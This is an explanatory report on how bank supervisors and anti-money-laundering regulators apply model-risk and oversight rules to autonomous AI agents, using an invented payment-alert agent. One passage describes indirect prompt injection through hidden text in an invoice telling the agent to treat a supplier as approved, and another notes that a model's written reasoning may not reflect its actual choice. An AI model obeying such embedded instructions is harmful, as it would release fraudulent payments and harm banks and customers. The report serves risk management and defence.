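# How Banking Supervisors and Anti-Money-Laundering Regulators Apply Their Rules to Autonomous AI Agents

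## AI agents in banks and the authorities that oversee them

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as a payment system or a database. In 2026 banks are trying agents on fraud alerts, loan applications and checks on new customers, among other tasks. Two kinds of public authority oversee this work. Prudential supervisors check that banks are safe and sound, while anti-money-laundering regulators check that banks keep criminal money out of the financial system and report it when they suspect it. Most of the rules that both apply are older than agents and were written for models that inform a human, suppliers that perform a service, staff who answer for decisions, and customers who are people or companies. An agent only partly resembles each of these, so banks and supervisors have to work out, rule by rule,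 what still applies.

### What makes a system an agent

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text. By itself, the model only turns input into output. A bank makes it into an agent by adding a goal, such as "resolve this alert", and tools, which connect the model to other software so that its output can trigger actions such as searching a customer's records, sending a message or making a payment. The bank also sets permissions, which limit what the tools can do. The agent then works in a loop in which the model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for choosing the next step. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or a limit.

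The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), defines an agent as a system that breaks an objective into sub-tasks, calls tools, observes the results and revises its approach. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, emphasizes independence instead. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agents as performing complex and extended tasks autonomously, "often making decisions and taking actions with limited human oversight". A system that plans its own steps but waits for an employee's approval before each action clearly meets the Cambridge definition but may not meet the FSB's.

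An invented example, the alert agent, can illustrate these parts and serve as a test case for each rule. A bank's monitoring software flags 20,000 payments a day as possible fraud or crime, and the alert agent reviews them. The agent runs on an outside company's model and can hold or release payments of up to $10,000; larger ones go to an employee. Suppose a small building firm is sending $6,000 to a supplier it has never paid before, and the software flags the payment. The agent searches the firm's payment history and finds nothing similar. It looks up the supplier in the company register, sees that it was registered three weeks ago, holds the payment and asks the customer for an invoice. When the invoice arrives, the agent checks the amount and account number against the payment, then releases the money or keeps the hold. Nobody wrote that sequence of steps in advance, and on another alert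 the agent might have stopped after the first search.

An agent that handles 20,000 alerts a day gets through about 14 a minute, day and night. An employee who spent ten minutes on each alert would manage 48 in an eight-hour day, so the bank would need more than 400 people to do the same work by hand. Saving that labor is most of the agent's appeal. But if the agent is wrong about one alert in a hundred, it makes 200 wrong decisions a day.

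The alert agent differs from the automated systems banks have used for decades because it can act without a person but lacks the predictability of a fixed script. A credit score comes from a statistical model that has learned patterns from past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows, and an employee or a separate rule determines what happens next. A chatbot produces text, which can mislead a customer but moves no money. A fixed script does act without a person, for example by holding every payment above $5,000 to a new payee. But a programmer chose each branch, the same input leads down the same path, and a tester can go through the paths one by one.

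The line between a chatbot and an agent is not sharp. A chatbot becomes a simple agent if the bank gives it a tool that changes a customer's address and lets the model decide when to use it, even though the model is unchanged. Much of an agent's risk comes from its permissions, which the bank sets.

### What banks use agents for, and how far

According to the FSB, banks are quickly building AI of all kinds into their operations and risk management, but are more cautious about using it in core financial decisions that face the customer. One large international bank in the FSB's case studies has an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect, which is known as human-in-the-loop. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in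 the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, although the FSB says only that the agent helped. The alert agent is more autonomous, since it acts on customers' payments without waiting for approval.

Banks are also promoting agents for wealth management, client vetting, treasury and trading, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited by PYMNTS in *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity*. In a survey of 1,100 executives by the consultancy Capgemini, summarised by Banking Dive, 75% of banks named customer service as a use for agents, nearly two-thirds named fraud detection, and three in five named loan processing and customer onboarding. Nearly half of the banks and insurers surveyed were creating jobs for people to supervise agents.

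Estimates of how many banks use AI agents vary between surveys. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 149 traditional financial institutions, including insurers and asset managers as well as banks, between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 45% were at least piloting agents and 23% said they had deployed them. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* cites an American Banker survey, commissioned by the AI vendor SoundHound AI, in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents and 33% said it was testing them in pilots. PYMNTS based a headline on a survey by the consultancy KPMG, which found that 51% of banks were piloting agents. That figure appears to come from KPMG's (2026) quarterly survey of 204 executives at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more.

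These results are broadly consistent, with roughly half of banks having at least a pilot and around a fifth having agents in real use. The outlier is a survey of 340 financial institutions by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% said they were running agents and another 11% did not know whether they had any. As the software vendor Cognetryx points out, the Alliance defined agents broadly enough to include simple task bots. Capgemini's 75% for customer service is also hard to reconcile with a deployment rate of about a fifth, unless many banks are counting pilots or ordinary chatbots.

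All of these figures should be discounted somewhat. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a way to measure the return. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of the firms, and 76% of the large institutions, also found the value of their AI difficult to measure. The survey's respondents volunteered and assessed themselves, and the Cambridge researchers warn that firms keen on AI were probably more likely to respond.

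Australia's prudential supervisor, APRA (2026), examined a selection of large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. It found that all of them were adopting AI, and many were trialling or introducing it for loan processing and for disrupting fraud and scams. This direct examination is firmer evidence than a questionnaire, but it concerns AI in general and includes no count of agents.

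Customers also have AI agents. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports that two industry leaders warn that banks never designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

### Who oversees the banks

A prudential supervisor wants the bank to stay solvent and keep working, so that depositors get their money and one bank's trouble does not spread to others. It can examine the bank's books and systems, make it hold more capital, restrict its business and, in many countries, remove its managers. Most of this happens in private. Supervisors can also impose fines, but they more often get banks to comply through capital requirements and restrictions on growth.

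Anti-money-laundering regulators, unlike banking supervisors, aim to ensure that crime leaves records the police can follow. They require banks to carry out customer due diligence, which means identifying customers and those acting for them and understanding what they use their accounts for. Banks must also monitor payments and file a suspicious activity report (in Australia, a suspicious matter report) when they suspect crime. A bank can be solvent and still fail to meet all these requirements. Penalties are mostly public and can be very large because each missed report may count as a separate breach. In serious cases, prosecutors bring criminal charges.

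Both kinds of authority acted against Commonwealth Bank of Australia in 2018. The bank had failed to report more than 53,000 large cash deposits on time because of a coding error in the software behind its deposit machines. AUSTRAC, the anti-money-laundering regulator, took the bank to court, and the bank paid a penalty of A$700 million. APRA, the banking supervisor, set up an inquiry into the bank's governance and culture and then required it to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. The bank kept that capital but could not use it freely until APRA was satisfied. The alert agent could likewise turn one software fault into tens of thousands of breaches.

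The two aims can also conflict. If the alert agent held every payment it reviewed, little criminal money would get through, but thousands of customers would be unable to pay their bills. Releasing every payment would avoid those delays, but the bank would then miss the crimes it has a duty to report.

| Authority | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Australia | Supervises banks, insurers and pension trustees for safety and soundness |
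| Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC) | Australia | Enforces anti-money-laundering law and receives suspicious matter reports |
| Federal Reserve | United States | Central bank; supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | United States | Charters and supervises national banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | United States | Insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System |
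| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | United States | Writes anti-money-laundering rules and receives suspicious activity reports |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | United Kingdom | Part of the Bank of England; supervises banks and insurers for safety and soundness |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | United Kingdom | Polices how firms treat customers and supervises banks' anti-money-laundering controls |
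| European Central Bank (ECB) | Euro area | Directly supervises the largest banks; leaves anti-money-laundering supervision to other authorities |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Singapore | Central bank, prudential supervisor and anti-money-laundering regulator in one |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | International | Coordinates national authorities and recommends policies |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | International | Sets anti-money-laundering standards, assesses countries against them and publicly lists those that fall short |

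American prudential supervisors also examine banks for compliance with anti-money-laundering law, so their work overlaps with FinCEN's. In 2024, FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in its monitoring, and the OCC capped the assets of the bank's American subsidiaries over the same failures.

### Laws, standards, guidance and letters

A rule's force depends on who made it and under what power. A bank that breaks a law passed by a legislature can end up in court. For example, the US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspicious payments. The bank has this duty whether an employee, a script or an AI agent reviewed the payment.

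Laws usually leave the detail to an authority and empower it to set standards, which banks must follow as they must follow the law. One example is CPS 230, APRA's standard on operational risk. American agencies issue regulations that have much the same effect.

In guidance, an authority describes how it thinks a bank can meet its duties, but the bank may choose another way if it can defend the choice. In April 2026, the three American prudential supervisors revised their guidance on model risk management, the testing and oversight that banks apply to quantitative models. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the revised guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes agents from its scope. The OCC (2026) has said that the agencies plan a request for information on banks' use of agents, an earlier step that gathers views without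 binding anyone.

Supervisors also write letters, either privately to one bank about what examiners found there or publicly to a whole industry. APRA sent an industry letter on AI in April 2026. The letter created no new rule, but in it APRA warned of stronger supervisory action and, where appropriate, enforcement. APRA can act on that warning by enforcing its existing standards, which it describes as technology agnostic, meaning that they apply whatever technology a bank uses. Because the letter shows how APRA interprets those standards, a bank that ignores it will find it hard to claim later that it was surprised.

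International bodies have less direct authority over banks. In October 2026 the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval (The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, 2026). The FSB's decisions create no legal obligations, so a bank does not break the law merely by lacking such triggers. The law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). This seems right, because national authorities are members of the FSB and an examiner can ask a bank about its triggers long before they become part of a standard. The FATF can apply stronger pressure, because banks elsewhere grow wary of dealing with a country on its list.

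### The three lines of defence

No supervisor can check 20,000 decisions a day at one bank, let alone at hundreds, so supervisors rely on banks to check themselves. Most large banks organise that checking into "three lines of defence". The first line is the business unit that takes the risk and must manage it day to day. The second is the risk management and compliance teams, which set limits and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that managers cannot suppress its findings.

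For the alert agent, the first line would be the payments team, which runs the agent and sets its goal and tools. The second line would test it before launch, question the $10,000 limit and monitor the agent's error rate. Auditors would later sample held and released payments to check whether the controls had worked.

All this depends on a bank's risk and audit functions understanding the systems its business units run. APRA found that many of these functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, and that their checks often came after the systems were in use. If auditors cannot reconstruct why the alert agent released a payment, they and the board have to rely on the payments team's explanation. APRA now expects both functions to have the technical means to assess agents independently.

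## Is an agent a model? Model risk rules and the exclusion of agents

For fifteen years, American banks based their model risk management on the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. If the alert agent were a model under that guidance, supervisors would expect the bank to list it, have independent staff test it before it handled a payment, and test it again after every important change. In April 2026 the American prudential supervisors replaced SR 11-7 and left agents out of the replacement. Whether model risk rules fit agents still matters, because British supervisors have made no similar exception and American banks have to test their agents somehow.

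### What SR 11-7 counted as a model

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions, such as those from statistics or economics, "to process input data into quantitative estimates". The full definition, which the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces, divides a model into an input component, a processing component that produces the estimates, and a reporting component that turns them into information a business can use. For a credit score, the inputs are an applicant's income and payment history, the processing is a formula fitted to past borrowers, and the report is a 3% chance of default. A method could count as a model even if its inputs were someone's judgments, but its output had to be quantitative.

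In this scheme, model risk is the harm that follows when a bank bases decisions on model outputs that are wrong or misused. A formula can contain an error, or a bank can use a sound formula for the wrong group, as when it uses a score fitted to salaried employees to assess farmers, whose income arrives once a year.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Those people need enough competence, the right incentives (not, for example, a bonus that depends on the launch date), and enough influence that others have to answer their objections.

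Validation, the independent check that a model is sound and works as intended, begins with a review of the model's conceptual soundness. The validator of a credit score reads the documentation, asks why the developers chose its variables, and checks that the people in the data resemble the bank's own customers. Validators commonly use sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see whether the output moves by a reasonable amount. For example, an extra $100 of income should not double the predicted chance of default.

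Ongoing monitoring begins after launch. Staff check that the model's input data are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval, and they compare its estimates with those of another model. They also count overrides, cases where an employee ignores or reverses the output. Frequent overrides often mean the model needs rebuilding.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes. If a credit model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank has to find out why. When developers adjust a model, they can test the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and the new version should perform better before it replaces the old one.

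Under SR 11-7, banks were also to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, and to review each model at least once a year. They were to validate material changes too, and to treat models bought from vendors the same way as those they built themselves. If a bank could not validate a model before using it, perhaps for lack of data, it was to tell senior management and add other controls.

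### The 2026 revision and its footnote

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies issued guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work. In its bulletin, the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

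The new guidance keeps effective challenge, the model inventory and the main parts of validation, in looser wording. It drops the annual review, so timing now depends on the model. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to a smaller bank whose models are unusually widespread and complex, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. They also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they can still act against a bank whose poor model management leads it to break the law or engage in unsafe practices.

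The definition of a model is now narrower. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. In a footnote to the definition, the agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." Other kinds of AI remain within its scope.

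The exclusion has an odd result for a payments team. If the software that flags payments uses a statistical model of fraud, the guidance covers validating that model. It does not cover validating the alert agent, which decides what to do about each flagged payment, or the fixed script that holds every payment above $5,000 to a new payee.

The same footnote leaves the controls for excluded tools to each bank's own risk management and governance practices. According to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, most commentators took the exclusion as a sign that the agencies were stepping back. The article itself argues that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework and that banks must govern it anyway. The footnote supports that argument, since it assumes that controls will exist, but it contains no method for choosing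 them. Another American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, concludes that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. Some state officials want more than that, and *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

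In its April bulletin, the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned in June, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), although regulators were by then looking more closely at how banks used AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, more than seven months after the promise. In its spring risk report, summarized in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC said banks may expand their use of agents "for material financial decisions" and listed validation among the problems the industry has no settled approach to.

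### The alert agent against the old definition

A bank that wanted to treat the alert agent as a model anyway would first have to identify its quantitative estimate. The underlying language model does produce estimates, because it calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, but nobody at the bank uses those numbers. The agent's output is an action, such as holding a payment or asking the building firm for an invoice. Developers could make the agent write down a probability of fraud before it acts, which would give validators something to score. But the agent might write "20%" and still hold the payment, because nothing guarantees that its action follows from the number.

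A larger difference is whether a person reviews the output before the bank acts on it. A loan officer who sees a 3% chance of default may know that the applicant lost her job last week, and can override the model. Nobody reads the alert agent's decision before the money moves, so nobody can catch an error and the bank has no overrides to count. The bank loses evidence that it would collect through normal use of an ordinary model. It can replace some of that evidence by having employees decide a random sample of alerts without seeing what the agent did, and then comparing the answers.

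Acting on an alert can also hide whether the alert was correct. A customer will probably complain if the agent releases a fraudulent payment, but if it holds a legitimate one and the customer gives up, the bank may never learn of the mistake. Money laundering that gets through seldom produces a complaint from anyone. Outcomes analysis would therefore detect some kinds of error more often than others. This makes an agent harder to validate, but credit models have long had a similar problem, because a bank cannot observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

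The agent may also treat the same alert differently on different days. A credit formula gives the same applicant the same score twice, whereas a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different search and then a different decision. This undermines simple sensitivity analysis. Suppose a validator runs the building firm's alert 100 times and the agent releases the payment in 3 runs. The validator changes the supplier's name to a foreign one, runs it another 100 times, and gets 8 releases. If the name made no difference, a gap of this size would still appear by chance more than one time in ten. The same percentages over 1,000 runs of each version would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Validators can do this work, and they know random processes from market simulations, but they need far more runs and have to compare distributions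 rather than single answers.

Adding a tool to an agent can create risks that the bank's earlier tests did not cover, even if the language model stays the same. Suppose the payments team gives the agent a tool that updates customers' phone numbers. A fraudster who fools the agent can now have the bank's security codes sent to his own phone. SR 11-7 called for validation when a bank extended a model beyond its original scope, and that principle works well enough for agents if the inventory entry describes the whole agent, including the model version, instructions, tools and permissions. An entry that names only the language model would not show the new tool.

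The old scheme is harder to apply to an agent's inputs. Validators test a conventional model with extreme values, such as an income of zero. The alert agent, however, reads an invoice that the criminal may have sent. Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller until February 2025, explains in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that attackers can embed instructions in a document that an AI system reads, a technique called indirect prompt injection. An attacker might use a line of white text on a white background to tell the agent to treat the supplier as already approved. Fraudsters have always adapted to fraud models, for instance by keeping payments just under a threshold, but they could not use the inputs to give a conventional model instructions.

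Finally, the vendor that supplies the language model will update it. Under SR 11-7, only approved parties could alter a model's code, and the bank had to log every change. A vendor may let the bank stay on a fixed version for a time, but it can retire that version when it chooses. The bank also knows little about how the vendor built the new one. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still treats understanding the vendor's design and development data as sound practice. It is more flexible on conceptual soundness, and lets a bank rely on benchmarking or measures of interpretability if evaluating the theory is impractical. That flexibility would suit language models better than SR 11-7 did, but the footnote excludes them from SR 26-2.

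### How much testing would be enough

Banks often test a system piece by piece, and for an agent this can mislead. Suppose the alert agent takes twelve steps on a typical alert and gets each step right 99.5% of the time. If any wrong step spoils the result, and errors strike independently, the chance of a correct result is

0.995¹² ≈ 0.942,

or about 94%. Every step might pass a test with a 99% threshold, and the agent would still spoil almost 1,170 of its 20,000 alerts a day. To get 99% of whole alerts right, it would need about 99.92% on each step.

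The assumptions are pessimistic. An agent can notice that a search failed and repeat it, and if it repairs half of its errors this way, the figure rises to 97%. Errors may also cluster in the same few difficult alerts, which leaves more of the others free of errors. The bank can't measure either effect from the results for single steps, so it has to test whole alerts from the flag to the final decision.

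How many alerts it has to test depends on how rare an error must be. Say the bank wants 95% confidence that the agent wrongly releases a payment on fewer than 1 in 10,000 alerts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through n independent alerts without a wrongful release would be 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times. The bank needs an n large enough to push that chance down to 5%:

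0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

So it needs about 30,000 alerts with no wrongful releases, or roughly 47,000 with one. Even if it meets that requirement, there could still be almost two wrongful releases a day.

The agent receives 30,000 alerts in a day and a half, but at ten minutes each, one employee would need 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work, to find the right answers. Ten minutes may not be enough to discover that a supplier is a front for someone else. The trials must also be independent. If 500 of the alerts come from the same scam, the bank learns little more from them than it would from one.

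A model update then puts the result in doubt, since the 30,000 alerts were a test of the old version. The bank can save the alerts with their correct answers and run the new version on them, but an agent's inputs depend partly on what it asks for. The new version might ask the building firm for a contract, when the file contains the invoice the old version asked for but no contract. The saved alerts also become outdated as fraudsters change their methods, and if developers tune the agent's instructions until it passes the same set of tests, it will be good at those tests but not necessarily at handling new alerts.

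### The British approach

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has kept AI inside its model rules. Its principles, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024, and PRA slides for an October 2025 meeting, the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), present them as expectations "for all model types". The definition of a model in SS1/23 is close to the 2011 American one but includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. This removes one obstacle to counting the alert agent as a model, because "hold" is a qualitative output, but it does not address the absence of a person between the output and the payment.

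The two countries also differ in which banks their rules cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limits SS1/23 to firms approved to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. SS1/23 therefore doesn't cover a digital bank that calculates its capital by the standard method, however many agents it runs. For a similar American bank, how far the American guidance applies would depend on the bank's size and the complexity of its models.

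It is less clear how the PRA applies the principles to agents in practice. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a discussion of AI and SS1/23 with chief risk officers from 21 firms, with an agenda that included what further guidance firms needed. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that firms at separate meetings supported the existing framework, particularly SS1/23. *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor* (April 2026), written by two of the Bank's deputy governors, reports that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, but also that risk management would have to evolve as firms deployed more complex systems.

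This is weak evidence that SS1/23 works for agents. Firms tend to like principles that let them choose the method, and a bank can be content with a framework it has not yet tried on anything like the alert agent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, however, describes SS1/23 as having "enforcement bite", a description that does not fit SR 26-2. A British bank within the scope of SS1/23 would find it hard to tell an examiner that its agent needed no validation, but it would have to work out for itself what validating an agent involves, much as an American bank does.

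### Adapting validation or replacing it

Banks have argued that model risk management can be extended to AI. In October 2025, before the agencies revised the guidance, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, told the White House science office that SR 11-7 remained "an effective foundation" even as banks adopted AI (*CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067*, 2025). The association was not disinterested, since it also sought clarifications that would make AI easier to adopt. But there is a good technical case for the same view, and it starts with the problems above.

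A simulated environment deals with several of these problems. The bank builds an imitation of its payment system, with invented customers who answer the agent's questions, and lets the agent act without moving any money. The test designers plant the frauds, so they know the right answers without paying anyone to investigate. If a new version of the agent asks for a contract, the simulated customer can produce one. After a vendor's update, the bank can rerun 30,000 alerts using only computing time. The simulation's realism is limited because simulated fraudsters try only the tricks their designers thought of, so a pass shows only that the agent can handle those. Scoring also needs care, because a test that counts only wrongful releases gives a perfect score to an agent that holds every payment.

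Continuous monitoring can catch some of what the simulation leaves out, but more slowly than its name suggests. Suppose an update raises the rate of wrongful releases from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from two a day to 20. Four employees can recheck about 190 alerts a day. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful release, they would need to recheck around 3,000 alerts, which would take sixteen days. By then the agent would have made more than 300 wrongful releases. If the bank instead gives the new version only 5% of alerts at first and has the same four employees recheck only those, detection takes just as long, but the new version makes about 16 wrongful releases in that time. This approach is close to the parallel running of old and new versions in the 2011 guidance, and it works only while the vendor keeps the old version available.

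Hsu thinks that adaptation of this kind is likely to go wrong. His essay warns of "category errors", in which supervisors treat a new thing as close enough to a familiar one and miss the difference until it causes a crisis. He points out that before 2008, banks and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as equally safe, whether they were corporate bonds or repackaged mortgage debt. Banks have separate frameworks for models, software and services they buy, and an AI system has features of each. Managing it only as a model would neglect what it does as software and the bank's dependence on its supplier. Even applying all three frameworks could fail if none of them covers what is new. Hsu also holds that standard validation techniques "cannot be applied to AI models" and that banks need evaluations, which are sets of tests designed for a particular AI application. He compares validation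 and evaluation to baseball and golf, because being good at one does not make a person good at the other.

The essay argues from experience and reports no experiment, and it goes too far on testing. Some of the practices Hsu recommends are recognizable from the 2011 guidance. Running a second AI model in parallel and comparing its answers is benchmarking. Scoring the alert agent on payments with known answers is outcomes analysis, which does not require understanding how the system works inside. Hsu is right about conceptual soundness, at least for now. A validator can ask why a credit formula includes income and get an answer, but nobody can go through the billions of numbers in a language model and explain why it held the building firm's payment. Hsu suggests relying instead on the reasoning the model writes out as it works. That helps an investigator see where a run went wrong, but a model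 can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

The OCC has since moved some way towards adapting model risk principles to agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners, certain principles "may be instructive" for agents if banks adjust them for systems that vary between runs and keep changing.

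Hsu's warning applies more strongly outside testing. Model validators estimate how often a system is wrong and under what conditions. They have had little reason to ask what else the system could do, because a credit score takes no actions. If the bank lowers the alert agent's limit from $10,000 to $1,000, the most the bank can lose on a wrongful release falls by 90%, even though the agent's error rate on the payments it still handles may not change.

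## Grading an agent by what it can do and what could go wrong

A bank can base its controls on how much harm a system's failure could do and how much authority the bank has given the system, adding controls as either rises. It does not need to decide first whether the system is a model. The OCC adopted this approach for its examiners in November 2026, soon after state regulators and Singapore's MAS published their own schemes.

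### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4 as Bulletin 2026-54, is a framework for examining AI in a bank's ordinary business, such as payments, lending and fraud detection. "Super intelligence" is just the OCC's new name for AI, taken from Executive Order 14434, which was published in the Federal Register on October 2. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

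The framework sets no requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. As with SR 26-2, examiners will not formally criticize a bank for failing to follow it, though federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile let them cite guidance as an example of sound practice. Banks will probably follow the framework anyway. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that they typically comply closely with such documents, and a bank that knows an examiner's questions in advance has good reason to prepare answers.

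The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It suggests that banks classify each use of AI by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by the "transfer of agency", or how much of the deciding and acting staff have handed to the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The OCC used AI to help draft the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

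Commonwealth Bank's unreported deposits support the principle, since a coding error in an ordinary program caused the failure. But risk depends on how likely a failure is as well as how bad it would be, and sophistication affects the likelihood. Suppose a fixed script and the alert agent can both release payments of up to $10,000. If the script is wrong once in a million payments and the agent once in 10,000, then at 20,000 payments a day the script wrongly releases one payment every 50 days and the agent two a day. The agent needs closer monitoring, even though both have the same powers.

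Consequences are still the better place to start, because a bank can assess them more easily than the error rate. It can check the agent's permissions in an afternoon by reading its settings, but would need about 30,000 test alerts to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human involvement and cybersecurity each come under two of them.

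| Pillar | Components | A question an examiner could ask about the alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which actions may the agent take, and which are off limits? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it releases a fraudulent payment or holds a legitimate one? |
| Control | Human involvement; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | What stops it from releasing a payment of $10,001? |
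| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human involvement; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for it, and who sees its error rate? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How fast can the payments team switch it off, and who reviews alerts then? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What shows that its controls still worked after the last update? |

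The purpose pillar comes first because the bank cannot grade an agent until it knows what the agent is able to do. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may write down what the agent is for and what it is not for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. An agent can often take more actions than the bank intends. For example, if the alert agent logs in with an employee's old account, it may have that employee's power to close accounts, even though nobody meant it to.

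Morrison Foerster lists nine factors for the risk pillar. Three concern the potential damage: the consequence of the decision, its impact on customers and finances, and whether the bank can reverse it. Two more, autonomy and the scope of permissions, concern how much authority the agent has. The other four are the sensitivity of its data, whether anyone can explain its output, the provenance of its components, and its interdependencies with other systems. Explainability and provenance depend partly on the technology, so sophistication can still affect the grade under the OCC's approach. A bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change.

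The framework also gives a method for sorting uses into risk tiers and defines each tier. The OCC labels both the method and the definitions "illustrative", so a bank can set different boundaries between tiers.

### Schemes in the American states and Singapore

The OCC described its framework as the first guidance of its kind, but state regulators had published a guide for their own examiners about seven weeks earlier. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group set out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, but most of the very largest are national banks under the OCC. The state guide therefore matters more for small banks, which are more likely to buy an agent than to build one. Two neighbouring banks could run the same purchased agent, and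 their examiners could use different guidance to assign its risk tier.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS issued its final guidelines on October 7, 2026, that they take effect a year later, and that institutions may introduce them in phases. They apply to every financial institution and every AI technology, so they cover agents. MAS addresses its expectations to institutions, whereas the OCC wrote for examiners and says that it expects nothing new of banks. Ignoring MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when assessing its risk.

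MAS seems to think agents may need more than its general guidelines. In July it was already working with the industry on separate safeguards for them, according to *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026). *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

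Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) notes that institutions can take different approaches in proportion to their risk profiles. To do so, they need to measure how much a given use of AI matters, which MAS calls its materiality. In its November 2025 consultation draft, MAS divided materiality into three dimensions. *Impact* was the harm the AI could do to the institution, its customers or others. *Complexity* concerned the technology, and *reliance* was how far the institution depended on the AI, including how much it let the AI do on its own.

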